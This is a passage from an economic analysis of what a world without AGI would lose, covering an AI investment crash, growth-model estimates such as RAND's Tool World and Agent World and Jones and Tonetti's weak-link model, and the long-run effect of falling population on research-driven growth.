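People who own shares spend less when their shares lose value. A common estimate is that they cut their spending by three cents for each dollar lost. At that rate, if American households lost $10 trillion, their spending would fall by $300 billion a year, or about 1 percent of American output. Richer households own most of the shares, so restaurants, travel companies and sellers of expensive goods would lose sales first.

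Credit could make a stall worse. AI companies invest in one another and buy from one another, so trouble at one can quickly spread to others. The IMF warned in its October report on financial stability that a fall could spread to world markets through these links and through the investors who own the companies, according to *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界. Lenders who lose money on data centres may then refuse loans to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. There was a small early sign of such strain in October, when worries about borrowing costs and AI profits drove down the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and two Australian data centre companies postponed selling shares to the public.

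The British report is fairly relaxed about this. It argues that AI shares rest on real investment, which companies often pay for out of their own profits, so a downturn is unlikely to be as bad as the 2008 financial crisis. The point about profits is a good one, because a company without debts can lose a lot of money without bringing down its bank, but it has become less true. According to The Next Web, the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. A credit officer at the rating agency Moody's still takes comfort from how much cash the largest companies had when the boom began, 凤凰网 reports.

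Real investment is not much protection against a stall. The price of existing shares can fall without anyone losing a job, but when companies stop spending hundreds of billions of dollars on construction, builders, electricians and chip workers lose their jobs directly. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that cutting American AI investment in half would remove spending worth 1.8 percent of GDP. Part of this loss would fall on Taiwan, South Korea and other countries that make the equipment.

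The same cuts would slow AI research, since developers would have fewer new chips to experiment with. A crash that began with a false rumour of a stall could therefore help cause a real stall.

### Workers, power and capital could move elsewhere

A crash would also free up resources. Electricians who wire data centres can wire houses and factories. Power companies could sell the electricity to other customers, probably for less, and investors would have money for other businesses. Central banks could cut interest rates, which encourages people to build. Over ten years, other industries would take up most of the resources AI companies now use, so a crash would cost much less than those companies had planned to spend.

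This argument is more convincing over ten years than over two. The IMF's January article calls such a shift of workers and capital "costly", with good reason. Chips designed for AI can run weather forecasts or simulate new materials, but they are of little use outside computing. An engineer in South Korea can't easily take a construction job in Texas. Businesses outside AI would also hesitate to expand while their customers were spending less. Governments usually borrow to support the economy at such times, but many already have large debts and are using up emergency energy reserves because of the war.

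How well the shift went would also depend on why AI had stalled. If AGI proved too difficult, companies could keep selling existing AI and save the cost of training better models, which might make some of them more profitable. If governments banned further development, they could announce the ban in advance to give investors time to adjust. If a war destroyed chip factories, share prices would be a minor concern compared with the war's other damage.

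### Railways and the dot-com crash

British investors went through something similar in the 1840s. At the peak of the railway boom in 1847, construction took up roughly 7 percent of national income, about twice the share Van Nieuwerburgh expects for American AI. Railway shares lost around two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Railway construction employed about 250,000 people in 1847 but fewer than 60,000 in 1850, and companies abandoned many lines that Parliament had approved. But thousands of miles of track remained, and passenger numbers kept rising through the crash.

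The dot-com crash was milder for most people. The Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell by 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and took about 15 years to return to its peak. The 2001 recession lasted only eight months, partly because the Federal Reserve cut interest rates steeply. Jobs recovered more slowly, and unemployment rose from about 4 percent in 2000 to 6.3 percent in mid-2003. Telephone companies had laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and many went bankrupt. Other companies later bought the fibre cheaply and used it for services such as online video. American productivity grew quickly until about 2004, well after investors had lost confidence in internet companies.

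The IMF has compared the AI boom with the dot-com boom several times. In January 2026 it noted that investment in information technology had reached its highest share of US output since 2001, but judged that stocks were less overvalued than before the dot-com crash, according to The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists*. Investment and debt have grown since then, so the comparison may be less reassuring now.

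An AI crash would leave behind chips, which data centres usually replace after several years, whereas railway track and optical fibre last for decades. Buildings, power lines and power stations would outlast the chips, as would the trained models, which cost almost nothing to store and copy. In "A bright winter" these models make AI cheap and ordinary by 2029, much as old fibre did for the internet. This is probably the most believable part of that story.

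Locomotives and computers kept improving after both crashes, which brought investors back. If AI's abilities had stalled permanently, recovery would have to come from lower prices and from companies learning to use the AI they already had.

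## Growth models for the next twenty years

In a crash, the economy would lose a few years of growth. To estimate how much output would be lost over two decades without AGI, economists use growth models, which are small sets of equations describing how workers, machines and new ideas produce output. In most of them, AI short of AGI adds little to growth by the mid-2040s. Estimates of how much AGI would add vary enormously, and so do estimates of the output lost without it.

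### How a model produces a number

Every growth model contains parameters, such as the share of income that people invest. Economists take some from official statistics and choose others so that the model reproduces past growth, which they call calibration. They then calculate each year's output from the year before.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, starts by modelling an economy without AI. People invest 20 to 30 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines and buildings wear out each year. Sytsma sets the productivity of research so that technology improves by 0.9 percent in 2025, about its recent pace. Over the next twenty years, technology improves by an average of 1.1 percent a year and the population grows by about 0.6 percent. Output grows by 1.8 percent a year, roughly the sum of the two plus a little for extra capital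 per worker. The Congressional Budget Office projects about the same growth.

This match suggests that the model describes today's economy reasonably well, but it provides no evidence about the parameters for AI, because no past economy had AI workers. Sytsma grades his parameters by the evidence behind them, and labels all those that describe AI agents either "highly speculative" or "pure speculation".

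### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma compares two extremes. In Tool World, AI only ever assists people. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can copy them at will. The two worlds are identical in 2025 but produce output differently:

Tool World: output = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

Agent World: output = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

Here K is capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, and α is capital's share of income, 0.35. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of people each agent can replace, which Sytsma sets between 1 and 10. If agents did as much work as all human workers together, output would immediately rise by 57 percent. It would eventually reach double its original level, as people invested part of the extra income in more capital.

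The number of agents depends on computing hardware. Investors spend between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP on it each year, and its price falls 15 percent a year. The parameter χ converts hardware into agents, and its highest value is 1,000 times its lowest. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also raises the number of agents each unit supports.

AI speeds up research too. In Tool World, it makes each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World, agents do research themselves, and each does the work of one to 20 human researchers.

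Nobody knows the right parameter values, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo method. He simulated both worlds 1,000 times over the period 2025 to 2045, drawing the parameters at random for each run.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

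On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World and ends up about 3.6 times as large. But a few extreme runs raise both averages, especially the size ratio. Sytsma reports some gaps of several orders of magnitude, and a single run in which Agent World ended 1,000 times as large would add 1 to the average ratio across the 1,000 runs. The median gap in growth, 2.6 points, is a better guide to a typical run. Over twenty years, a gap of that size would make Agent World about 1.65 times as large as Tool World.

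The extreme runs are also the hardest to believe. Growth tends to be fastest in the runs with the most agents, and some runs have thousands of agents for every human. Sytsma sets no explicit limit on the electricity the agents would need.

Very fast growth comes mainly from research. Where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. Where they make up at least 90 percent, the gap exceeds 15 percentage points a year by 2045 and may exceed 30 (Sytsma's figures are inconsistent). Sytsma concludes that automating only part of research may bring little of the benefit. But runs with few AI researchers presumably have few AI workers of any kind, so we can't tell from them what automating part of research would do by itself.

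Tool World grows faster than Agent World in about 2 percent of runs, and only by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In these runs agents are inefficient and hardware is scarce. Research in Agent World also falls behind when agents are few because the equations give its human researchers no AI assistance, whereas a real society that built AGI would keep its tools. The 2 percent figure depends on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so it is not a probability.

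Part of the gap between the two worlds follows from how Sytsma defined them. The size of the human population limits Tool World by definition, as he points out, while Agent World can add workers by buying hardware. He also assumes that agents are safe, that they can replace people perfectly, and that the change causes no mass unemployment or political backlash.

Tool World, on the other hand, probably understates the gains from AI. Its tools help researchers, but they don't directly make programmers or radiologists more productive, whereas real tools have done so in trials. The 0.2 points that tools add to growth may therefore be too low.

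Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's greater safety would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for its lower output until 2045. The lower figure is for a society that strongly dislikes risk, because such a society gives little weight to a small chance of enormous wealth. Sytsma discounts future output by 8 percent a year, which shrinks the gains of the 2040s. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, safety would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times one year's GDP.

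### Why free software would not make us rich

In Agent World, AI can do every job, so no task holds back the others. If AI falls short of AGI, people still have to do some of the work, and production may depend on it. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this kind of dependence in 1993 in his O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Charles Jones of Stanford calls a task a weak link if it is essential to production and limits output however cheap the other tasks become.

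How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can use more of one thing in place of another. At σ = 0 they need everything in fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for each frame. At σ = 1 they spend the same share of their budget on a task however cheap it gets. Between these values, a task that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of the budget even though producers use more of it.

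To see what happens when some tasks become free, let F be the output of those tasks and G the output of all others. Total output Y is then given by

Y^r = aF^r + bG^r, where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights a and b are fixed, and r is negative whenever σ is below 1. In a competitive market, each term on the right makes up the same fraction of the total as its tasks' share of costs. If the tasks that will become free have a cost share of s, then

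bG^r = (1 − s)Y^r

Now suppose F becomes unlimited. An infinitely large number raised to a negative power is zero, so the first term disappears. If G stays the same, the new output Z satisfies

Z^r = bG^r = (1 − s)Y^r

Z/Y = (1 − s)^(1/r) = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is one half, the exponent is −1 and output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. If tasks with a cost share of 30 percent became free, output would be multiplied by 1/0.7, a gain of about 43 percent. The table gives the gain for other values of σ.

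| Cost share of free tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| 30% | 9% | 17% | 43% | 192% |
| 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

In a recent essay Jones calculated that GDP would rise by only 19 percent if AI replaced half of all inputs to production, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). That matches the table at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5 the same change would double output, so the result depends heavily on σ, which economists can't measure precisely. One recent estimate for capital and labour is 0.4 to 0.5. But history suggests that σ is below 1. Jones notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American incomes have kept growing by about 2 percent a year.

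The formula also keeps G fixed, which assumes that people whose tasks become free stop contributing. Over twenty years, many of them would find other work. If all the labour and capital released from the free tasks moved to the remaining ones and was equally productive there, a cost share of 30 percent at σ = 0.5 would roughly double output instead of raising it by 43 percent. This is an upper limit, since not every translator can become an electrician, but it shows that retraining could matter more than the free tasks themselves.

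### Simulating gradual automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model automation as a gradual process. Either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch to a machine once it becomes cheaper. New ideas improve the machines, so firms automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output funds research that produces more ideas. Growth therefore tends to accelerate, while weak links hold it back.

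To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The data also imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at their tasks. ChatGPT's judgments about factories in the 1950s are shaky evidence, and Jones and Tonetti called them the key weak link in the results in an early draft.

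Jones and Tonetti consider a scenario resembling a stall, in which machines kept improving after 1950 but never took over any new tasks. American private business would have lost at least 87 percent of the TFP growth it had between 1950 and 2023. The result depends heavily on σ, which they set at 0.3. The loss is 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and 134 percent if it is 0.5, and a loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. A stall in AI should do less harm, because companies could still apply existing AI to new tasks and automate others with different machines.

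Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. In their main case, automation continues much as it has since 1950. The latest figures come from the May 2026 slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026). Compared with a path of steady 2 percent growth, income per person is 4 percent higher in 2040, 15 percent higher in 2060 and 38 percent higher in 2080. The 2040 figure has hardly changed from the 4 percent that Jones and Tonetti estimated in January, but they put the 2060 gain at 19 percent in January and 13 percent in March.

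If machines eventually do everything in the model, growth explodes. In the version closest to a world without AGI, 3 percent of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year. The two paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. However, even in the version with full automation, machines take over the last tasks long after 2045, so the comparison is between very late AGI and none at all, and it doesn't show that AGI would make no difference by 2045.

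In a second case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The simulation has growth rising from 4.7 percent in 2020 to 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, when income per person is 3.2 times what it would have been on the old trend. But the IMF expects the American economy to grow by only 2.3 percent in 2026, so any such acceleration would come later than simulated.

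The main case may also understate what AI contributes, because it measures income against a trend that AI might be needed to sustain. Each great invention makes large improvements possible for a while, and then further improvements get harder to find. Jones suggested in a Stanford podcast interview (McDowell 2026) that electricity, engines and computers may each have kept growth at 2 percent when it would otherwise have slowed. AI could do the same for another fifty years. The statistics would then show no acceleration, although people would have been poorer without AI.

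### Objections to the weak-link model

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) calls the January draft a reasonable way to measure past automation but sees nothing in it that is specific to AI. In its model, each new idea helps with all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct research at whatever was holding them back. The model also can't represent AI that improves AI, because it treats all ideas alike. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI and who could do tasks that now need people. He also doubts that research will keep following rules estimated from the past forty years or more, since AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

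His last objection is that, in the model, either a person or a machine does each task, so a tool never makes someone better at a task that only people can do. In practice, a nurse with a good diagnostic assistant may treat more patients.

The objections about digital workers and self-improving AI matter less if AGI is never built, because both could make AGI arrive sooner. The points about directing research at bottlenecks and about joint work apply just as much to tool AI. They suggest that Jones and Tonetti's 4 percent is too low even for a world without AGI. Coey doesn't estimate by how much, and he admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

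Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He thinks robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030. From then on the weak links would be things like energy instead of human labour, and Jones's choice of σ would no longer matter. Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably do for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 machines will be better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

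He bases this partly on METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete, and claims that the pattern extends to physical work. So far it doesn't fully hold even for other computer work, such as freelance projects. Jones points out that driverless cars have taken more than twenty years since the American military's robot race in 2005. McCluskey has a better point about the data, which end between 2017 and 2023 and so contain almost nothing about current AI. But his forecast describes a world with AGI. If he is right about what AGI would do, a world that never built it would forgo far more than Jones and Tonetti's simulations suggest.

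### Low and high estimates

Daron Acemoglu of MIT made the best-known low estimate in 2024. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over within ten years, a little under 5 percent, by an average cost saving of about 14 percent. The product is a TFP gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 points a year. The value of σ hardly matters for savings this small, so critics have argued about the two inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and calculated 0.7 points a year.

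Anthropic reached a still higher figure in November 2025 by a similar method. It had its model Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, and concluded that the models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over a decade if everyone adopted them. Of these estimates, this one comes closest to describing a freeze in AI's abilities. It is probably too high, because it leaves out the time people spent checking and correcting Claude's answers afterwards, and Anthropic has an interest in a high number.

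The table compares the estimates. Those by Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, and Anthropic cover only ten years. The last column generously assumes that growth stays higher for another ten.

| Estimate | Main assumption | Effect on growth | Extra output after about 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI takes over under 5% of tasks in ten years | Under 0.1 points a year | Under 2% |
| Sytsma, Tool World | AI tools help only researchers | 0.2 points a year | 3% |
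| Jones and Tonetti, main case | Automation continues as in the past | Growth reaches 2.3% by 2040 | 4% |
| Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's method with different evidence | 0.7 points a year | 15% |
| Anthropic | Everyone adopts the models of 2025 | 1.8 points a year | 42% |
| Sytsma, Agent World | AI can replace people in every job | 2.6 points a year more than Tool World (median) | 65% more than Tool World |
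| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | All machines improve as fast as computers | Growth reaches 13% by 2040 | 220% |

The estimates from Acemoglu and from Aghion and Bunel are for TFP, Sytsma's are for total GDP, and Jones and Tonetti's are for income per person. The differences between these measures are small compared with the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

### How much growth would be lost by 2045?

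Without AGI, the economy would still grow. At Tool World's rate of 2 percent a year, it would be about 49 percent larger in 2045 than in 2025, compared with about 146 percent larger at Agent World's median rate of 4.6 percent. By this comparison, output in 2045 would be about 40 percent lower without AGI.

This figure depends most on when AGI would otherwise have arrived. If that would have been in the 2040s or later, the loss by 2045 is close to zero, because factories, hospitals and governments would have had little time to change. If AGI would have arrived by 2030, with capable robots soon after, the loss could be far more than 40 percent. AI is improving quickly enough that Jones and Tonetti's main case looks too slow for a world that does build AGI. But Sytsma leaves out every cost of the transition, so his median seems closer to what AGI could add if all went well than to a central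 forecast.

The models differ mainly in whether production still needs people. With σ at 0.2, AI that is infinitely good at half of all work raises output by 19 percent, while AI that is only as good as people at all of it lets output grow as fast as investors can add hardware. Without AGI, some work always needs people, so the estimates fall in a narrower range, from almost no extra output after twenty years to about 42 percent. The actual gain depends on how many tasks AI takes over, how much it saves on each, and whether the people it frees find useful work elsewhere.

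## Long-run growth when only people do the research

Economists can reasonably assume that new ideas will keep arriving at about the usual rate over twenty years, but over a century or more the rate depends on how many people do research, unless AGI can do it instead. The world's population will probably start to shrink this century. In the main theory linking population to growth, technological progress would then slow almost to a stop.

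### Why progress depends on the number of researchers

A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program once somebody has written it. Paul Romer based a theory of growth on this property of ideas in 1990 and later won a Nobel Prize for it. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) explains that income per person depends on the total number of ideas, not the number per person, because everyone can use every idea. More researchers find more ideas, which can raise everyone's income.

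Jones and several other economists developed semi-endogenous growth theory, in which long-run growth comes from research but needs an ever-growing number of researchers. A simple version has one equation for new ideas:

g = θL^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, L is the number of researchers, and θ measures how productive they are. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles g. If λ is smaller, g less than doubles because some researchers discover the same things. The exponent β measures how much harder technology becomes to improve as it advances. At β = 3, doubling the level of technology makes the next 1 percent improvement 2³ = 8 times as hard.

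Suppose the number of researchers grows at a rate of n a year. L^λ then grows at λn, and A^β grows at βg. Growth can stay constant only if the two rise equally fast, so that the extra researchers exactly make up for the extra difficulty:

βg = λn

g = λn/β

The share of people who do research can't exceed 100 percent, so in the long run n, the growth rate of the number of researchers, can't be higher than population growth. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, λ is 1 and β is 3, technology grows by λn/β, or 0.33 percent a year. If the population stays constant, technology still improves, but ever more slowly. This long-run growth rate doesn't depend on θ, so making researchers permanently more productive raises the level of technology, but growth eventually returns to the same rate.

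The formula applies to the whole group of countries that do research, because ideas cross borders. Singapore's growth, for example, depends very little on how many inventors live there.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on β. One of its main examples is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The other is the American economy as a whole, where research spending, measured by the number of researchers it could pay for, has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has stayed flat or fallen.

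The two examples give very different values of β. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold, but the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year for four decades, so β for chips is only about 0.2. For the whole economy it is about 3 if λ is 1, and for corn and soybean yields it is 6 or 7. Jones reports that Bloom and colleagues found β above zero almost everywhere they looked, including in the treatment of cancer and heart disease.

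Fernald and Jones (2014) reached a similar result in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* using only aggregate data. They found that technology grew by 1.61 percent a year while the number of researchers grew by 4.2 percent. If growth was steady, λ/β is 1.61/4.2, or 0.38, close to the one third that β = 3 implies.

Part of the decline in research productivity may be temporary. The share of American workers doing research has tripled since the 1960s, according to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024). If the most able people were already researchers, the newcomers would lower researchers' average ability. Ekerdt and Wu found that people who left research for other work had earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that those on the margin of the profession are less able than its typical members. From such earnings data, they estimate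 that the average ability of researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

The average ability of researchers should stop falling once the share of people in research stops rising. Earlier estimates of β treated this temporary decline as permanent. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that correcting this mistake makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. This is equivalent to dividing β by 1.85, so an estimate of 3 would become about 1.6. By this measure, the changing ability of researchers accounts for nearly half of the fall in research productivity.

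Earnings are an imperfect measure of research ability, but patent citations show a similar pattern. In their July 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu compare inventors by the decade of their first patent. Those who started in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations for their patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Inexperience might explain some of the gap. New inventors may also have more to learn than they used to, which would mean that ideas really are getting harder to find.

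### Most past growth came from sources that run out

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since the 1950s, far more than λn/β would give. Jones explains the difference with a rough breakdown that assumes λ/β is one third and the labour force grows by 1 percent a year.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The share can't exceed 100% |
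| More schooling | 0.5 | People can't study for their whole lives |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 | Eventually no waste is left to remove |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Nothing, as long as the population keeps growing |
| A larger share of people in paid work | 0.2 | The share can't exceed 100% |

About 85 percent of growth therefore came from sources that must eventually run out. One of them, rising education, already seems to be fading. Average schooling in the United States rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 at the end of the century, but graduation rates have levelled off since the 1990s. If all four sources stopped and population growth continued, income per person would grow by only 0.3 percent a year.

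The breakdown is rough. Official figures probably undercount research, since they leave out most of the work of starting new kinds of businesses, and nobody knows how much of the research in Germany, Japan or China to include. But even large errors would not change the main point, which is that the growth rate people in rich countries are used to depends on a rising share of educated people and researchers.

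### The Empty Planet

*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) examines what happens in these models if the population shrinks permanently. Jones calls the outcome the Empty Planet result, after a book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson about falling birth rates.

The result follows from the equation for ideas. Since A^β grows at the rate βg, the amount it gains each year is

βg × A^β = βθL^λ

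The level of technology has dropped out of the right-hand side, so A^β simply adds up all the research that people have ever done. Now let the number of researchers shrink at a rate of η a year from a starting level of L₀. L^λ then shrinks at λη a year, and all future values of L^λ together add up to L₀^λ/(λη), which is a finite number. If technology starts at A₀ and grows at g₀ when the decline begins, it can never rise above a final level A*, where

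A*^β = A₀^β + βθL₀^λ/(λη)

Dividing both sides by A₀^β, and using g₀ = θL₀^λ A₀^(−β), gives

A*/A₀ = (1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β)

With β = 3 and λ = 1, if technology starts out growing by 1 percent a year and the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, technology would level off at (1 + 6)^(1/3), or about 1.9, times its starting level. All the research people would ever do after the decline began would equal only 200 years of research at the starting rate.

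The table shows how long this takes. The last column shows technology if the population stayed constant instead.

| Years after the decline begins | Population left | Growth of technology per year | Technology (start = 1) | Technology with a constant population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 78% | 0.33% | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 61% | 0.18% | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| 200 | 37% | 0.08% | 1.69 | 1.91 |
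| 500 | 8% | 0.01% | 1.87 | 2.52 |

For the first century, growth is not much different if the population shrinks than if it stays constant. Growth slows mostly because the number of researchers has stopped growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. A world without AGI could therefore have slow growth well before its population fell noticeably.

A faster population decline lowers the ceiling on income per person. Jones calculates that if the population shrank by 1 percent a year, income per person would end up 60 to 90 percent above its starting level. There would be a ceiling even if ideas did not get harder to find (β = 0), as Romer's model assumes. In that case, a constant population would bring steady growth forever, but with a population shrinking by 1 percent a year, income per person would level off at 2.7 times its starting level.

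Jones argues that people in a shrinking population would not each keep inheriting more machines and buildings, because machines wear out by 3 to 5 percent or more a year, much faster than populations shrink. Land and minerals last longer, but they produce little without people to work with them, so even a single person who owned the whole planet would not be especially rich.

The model optimistically assumes that knowledge is never lost. Jones mentions that the people of Tasmania lost technologies over thousands of years of isolation. Written records make this less likely today, but making an advanced chip also takes skills that engineers learn from one another, and a much smaller population might not preserve all of them.

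### How soon will the population shrink?

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent in the projections of a decade earlier. The population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas with 28 percent of the world's people, including China, Germany, Japan and Russia.

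Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think the decline will come much sooner. They judge that in 2026 women are probably already having too few children to keep the world's population constant. That takes about 2.2 children per woman worldwide, more than the usual figure of 2.1, mainly because more children die young in poor countries. They estimate current fertility at no more than 2.19, while the UN's figure is 2.23, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. The population would still grow for a few decades because there are so many young adults, peaking at about 9 billion around 2056 if current trends continue.

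The year in which global fertility fell below the replacement rate is uncertain, because the two estimates differ by a few hundredths of a child, less than the likely error in the data. Fernández-Villaverde had already suggested in 2024 that this happened in 2023, according to Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren't Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed*. The decline itself is much clearer. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that, in recent data, 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. Fertility has also fallen in middle-income countries, to about 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia in 2025.

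If women had 1.8 children on average and generations were 30 years apart, the population would eventually shrink by about 0.5 percent a year, the rate in the table above. At 1.5 children, the rate would be a little over 1 percent. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect about 1.5 children per woman in northern Europe, 1.2 in Latin America and close to 1 in East Asia, so 0.5 percent may be too low.

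The number of researchers could follow a different path from the population. Many of today's researchers live in countries whose populations have already peaked. The UN expects the population of those countries to fall by 14 percent over thirty years. But India and much of Africa are still growing and could train far more scientists than they do now.

### Falling birth rates have not hurt growth so far

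The number of births per 100 people fell from 3.78 to 1.71 worldwide between 1950 and 2025, so economists can check whether growth has suffered. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott did this in 2026 by comparing countries with different birth rates. According to a summary by MIT, they found that where the birth rate was one point lower, output per working-age adult was about 22 percent higher after forty years and 29 percent higher after sixty, and total output did not fall.

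One theory is that firms short of young workers invest in labour-saving machines. Deaths in the Second World War provide some support for this. Countries that lost more soldiers, who were mostly young men, later had higher income per person, while countries that lost more civilians had lower income.

These findings are good news for the next few decades, but they do not contradict the Empty Planet result. A country with few births can buy robots designed by engineers elsewhere, and the number of researchers worldwide grew in almost every one of those seventy years. Comparing countries cannot show what would happen if the number of researchers fell everywhere at once.

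Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, counts the effect of a smaller population on technology but still finds that continued low fertility would harm American living standards only slightly, and only after a long time. Raising fertility to replacement level would lower living standards for several decades, presumably because workers would have more children to support. This fits the table, in which a shrinking population is only slightly worse off than a constant one after fifty years. Governments would therefore have to pay for higher birth rates long before anyone saw the benefit.

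### Hanson's innovation pause

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson estimates how much innovation is left. He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. If the economy shrinks forever, its total future output is finite, and so is the total amount of future innovation.

Hanson measures that amount in years of ordinary progress. He compares two economies that start out the same size. One doubles every D years, and the other halves every H years. The shrinking economy's total output over all future time is H/ln 2 times its starting annual output. After T years, the growing one has produced (D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1) times the same amount. Setting the two equal gives

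T = D·log₂(1 + H/D)

The world economy has doubled about every 23.9 years since 1980. Hanson assumes that the population will halve every 60 years, which corresponds to about 1.5 children per woman. The formula then gives 43 years' worth of innovation after the decline begins. He expects the decline to begin in about 30 years, so roughly 73 years' worth of innovation remains in total. That total would be 58 years if the population halved every 30 years, and 92 if it halved every 120.

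Jones's formula gives almost the same answer. If λ is 1, growth was steady, and research effort was doubling every D years before the decline, then βg₀ equals ln 2/D. A halving time of H means that η equals ln 2/H. Putting these values into the Empty Planet formula gives exactly D·log₂(1 + H/D), measured in years of growth at the old rate. The numbers also match, because β = 3 and 1 percent growth imply a doubling time of 23.1 years. If ordinary progress means 1 percent a year, Hanson's 73 years would raise technology to about 2.1 times today's level.

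The two models therefore differ mainly in how research effort is measured. Jones measures it by the number of people, while Hanson uses the size of the whole economy, which he assumes will shrink as fast as the population. This assumption is probably too pessimistic at first, since output per person would still be rising. However, *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* argues that a shrinking economy would also lose the savings from large-scale production, and that an older population would have more retirees to support.

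Hanson also assumes that growth continues at its old rate until it reverses. He admits that this overstates how much innovation is left, because a real economy would slow down first. The date of the peak matters just as much. A peak in thirty years is close to Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's estimate, but if the UN is right about the mid-2080s, the total would be about 100 years' worth of innovation instead of 73.

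Hanson calls the decline a pause because he expects growth to restart long after fertility recovers, perhaps many centuries from now. In Jones's model, the population shrinks forever. One of Hanson's readers objected that innovation would only slow down, because some people would still invent things. This is true in both models, but the remaining inventions would add up to little.

Hanson thought people would find it hard to build human-level AI before the pause. The rapid progress of 2026 makes this look less likely than when he wrote. But if AGI does prove very difficult, a shrinking population would reduce the chance of building it in each later century, which could make a long delay permanent.

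### What could raise the ceiling or remove it

People have suggested several ways to keep progress going without AGI. To see what each could do, write the number of researchers as the population P times the share who do research, s, and include their average ability, h:

g = θ(s × h × P)^λ A^(−β)

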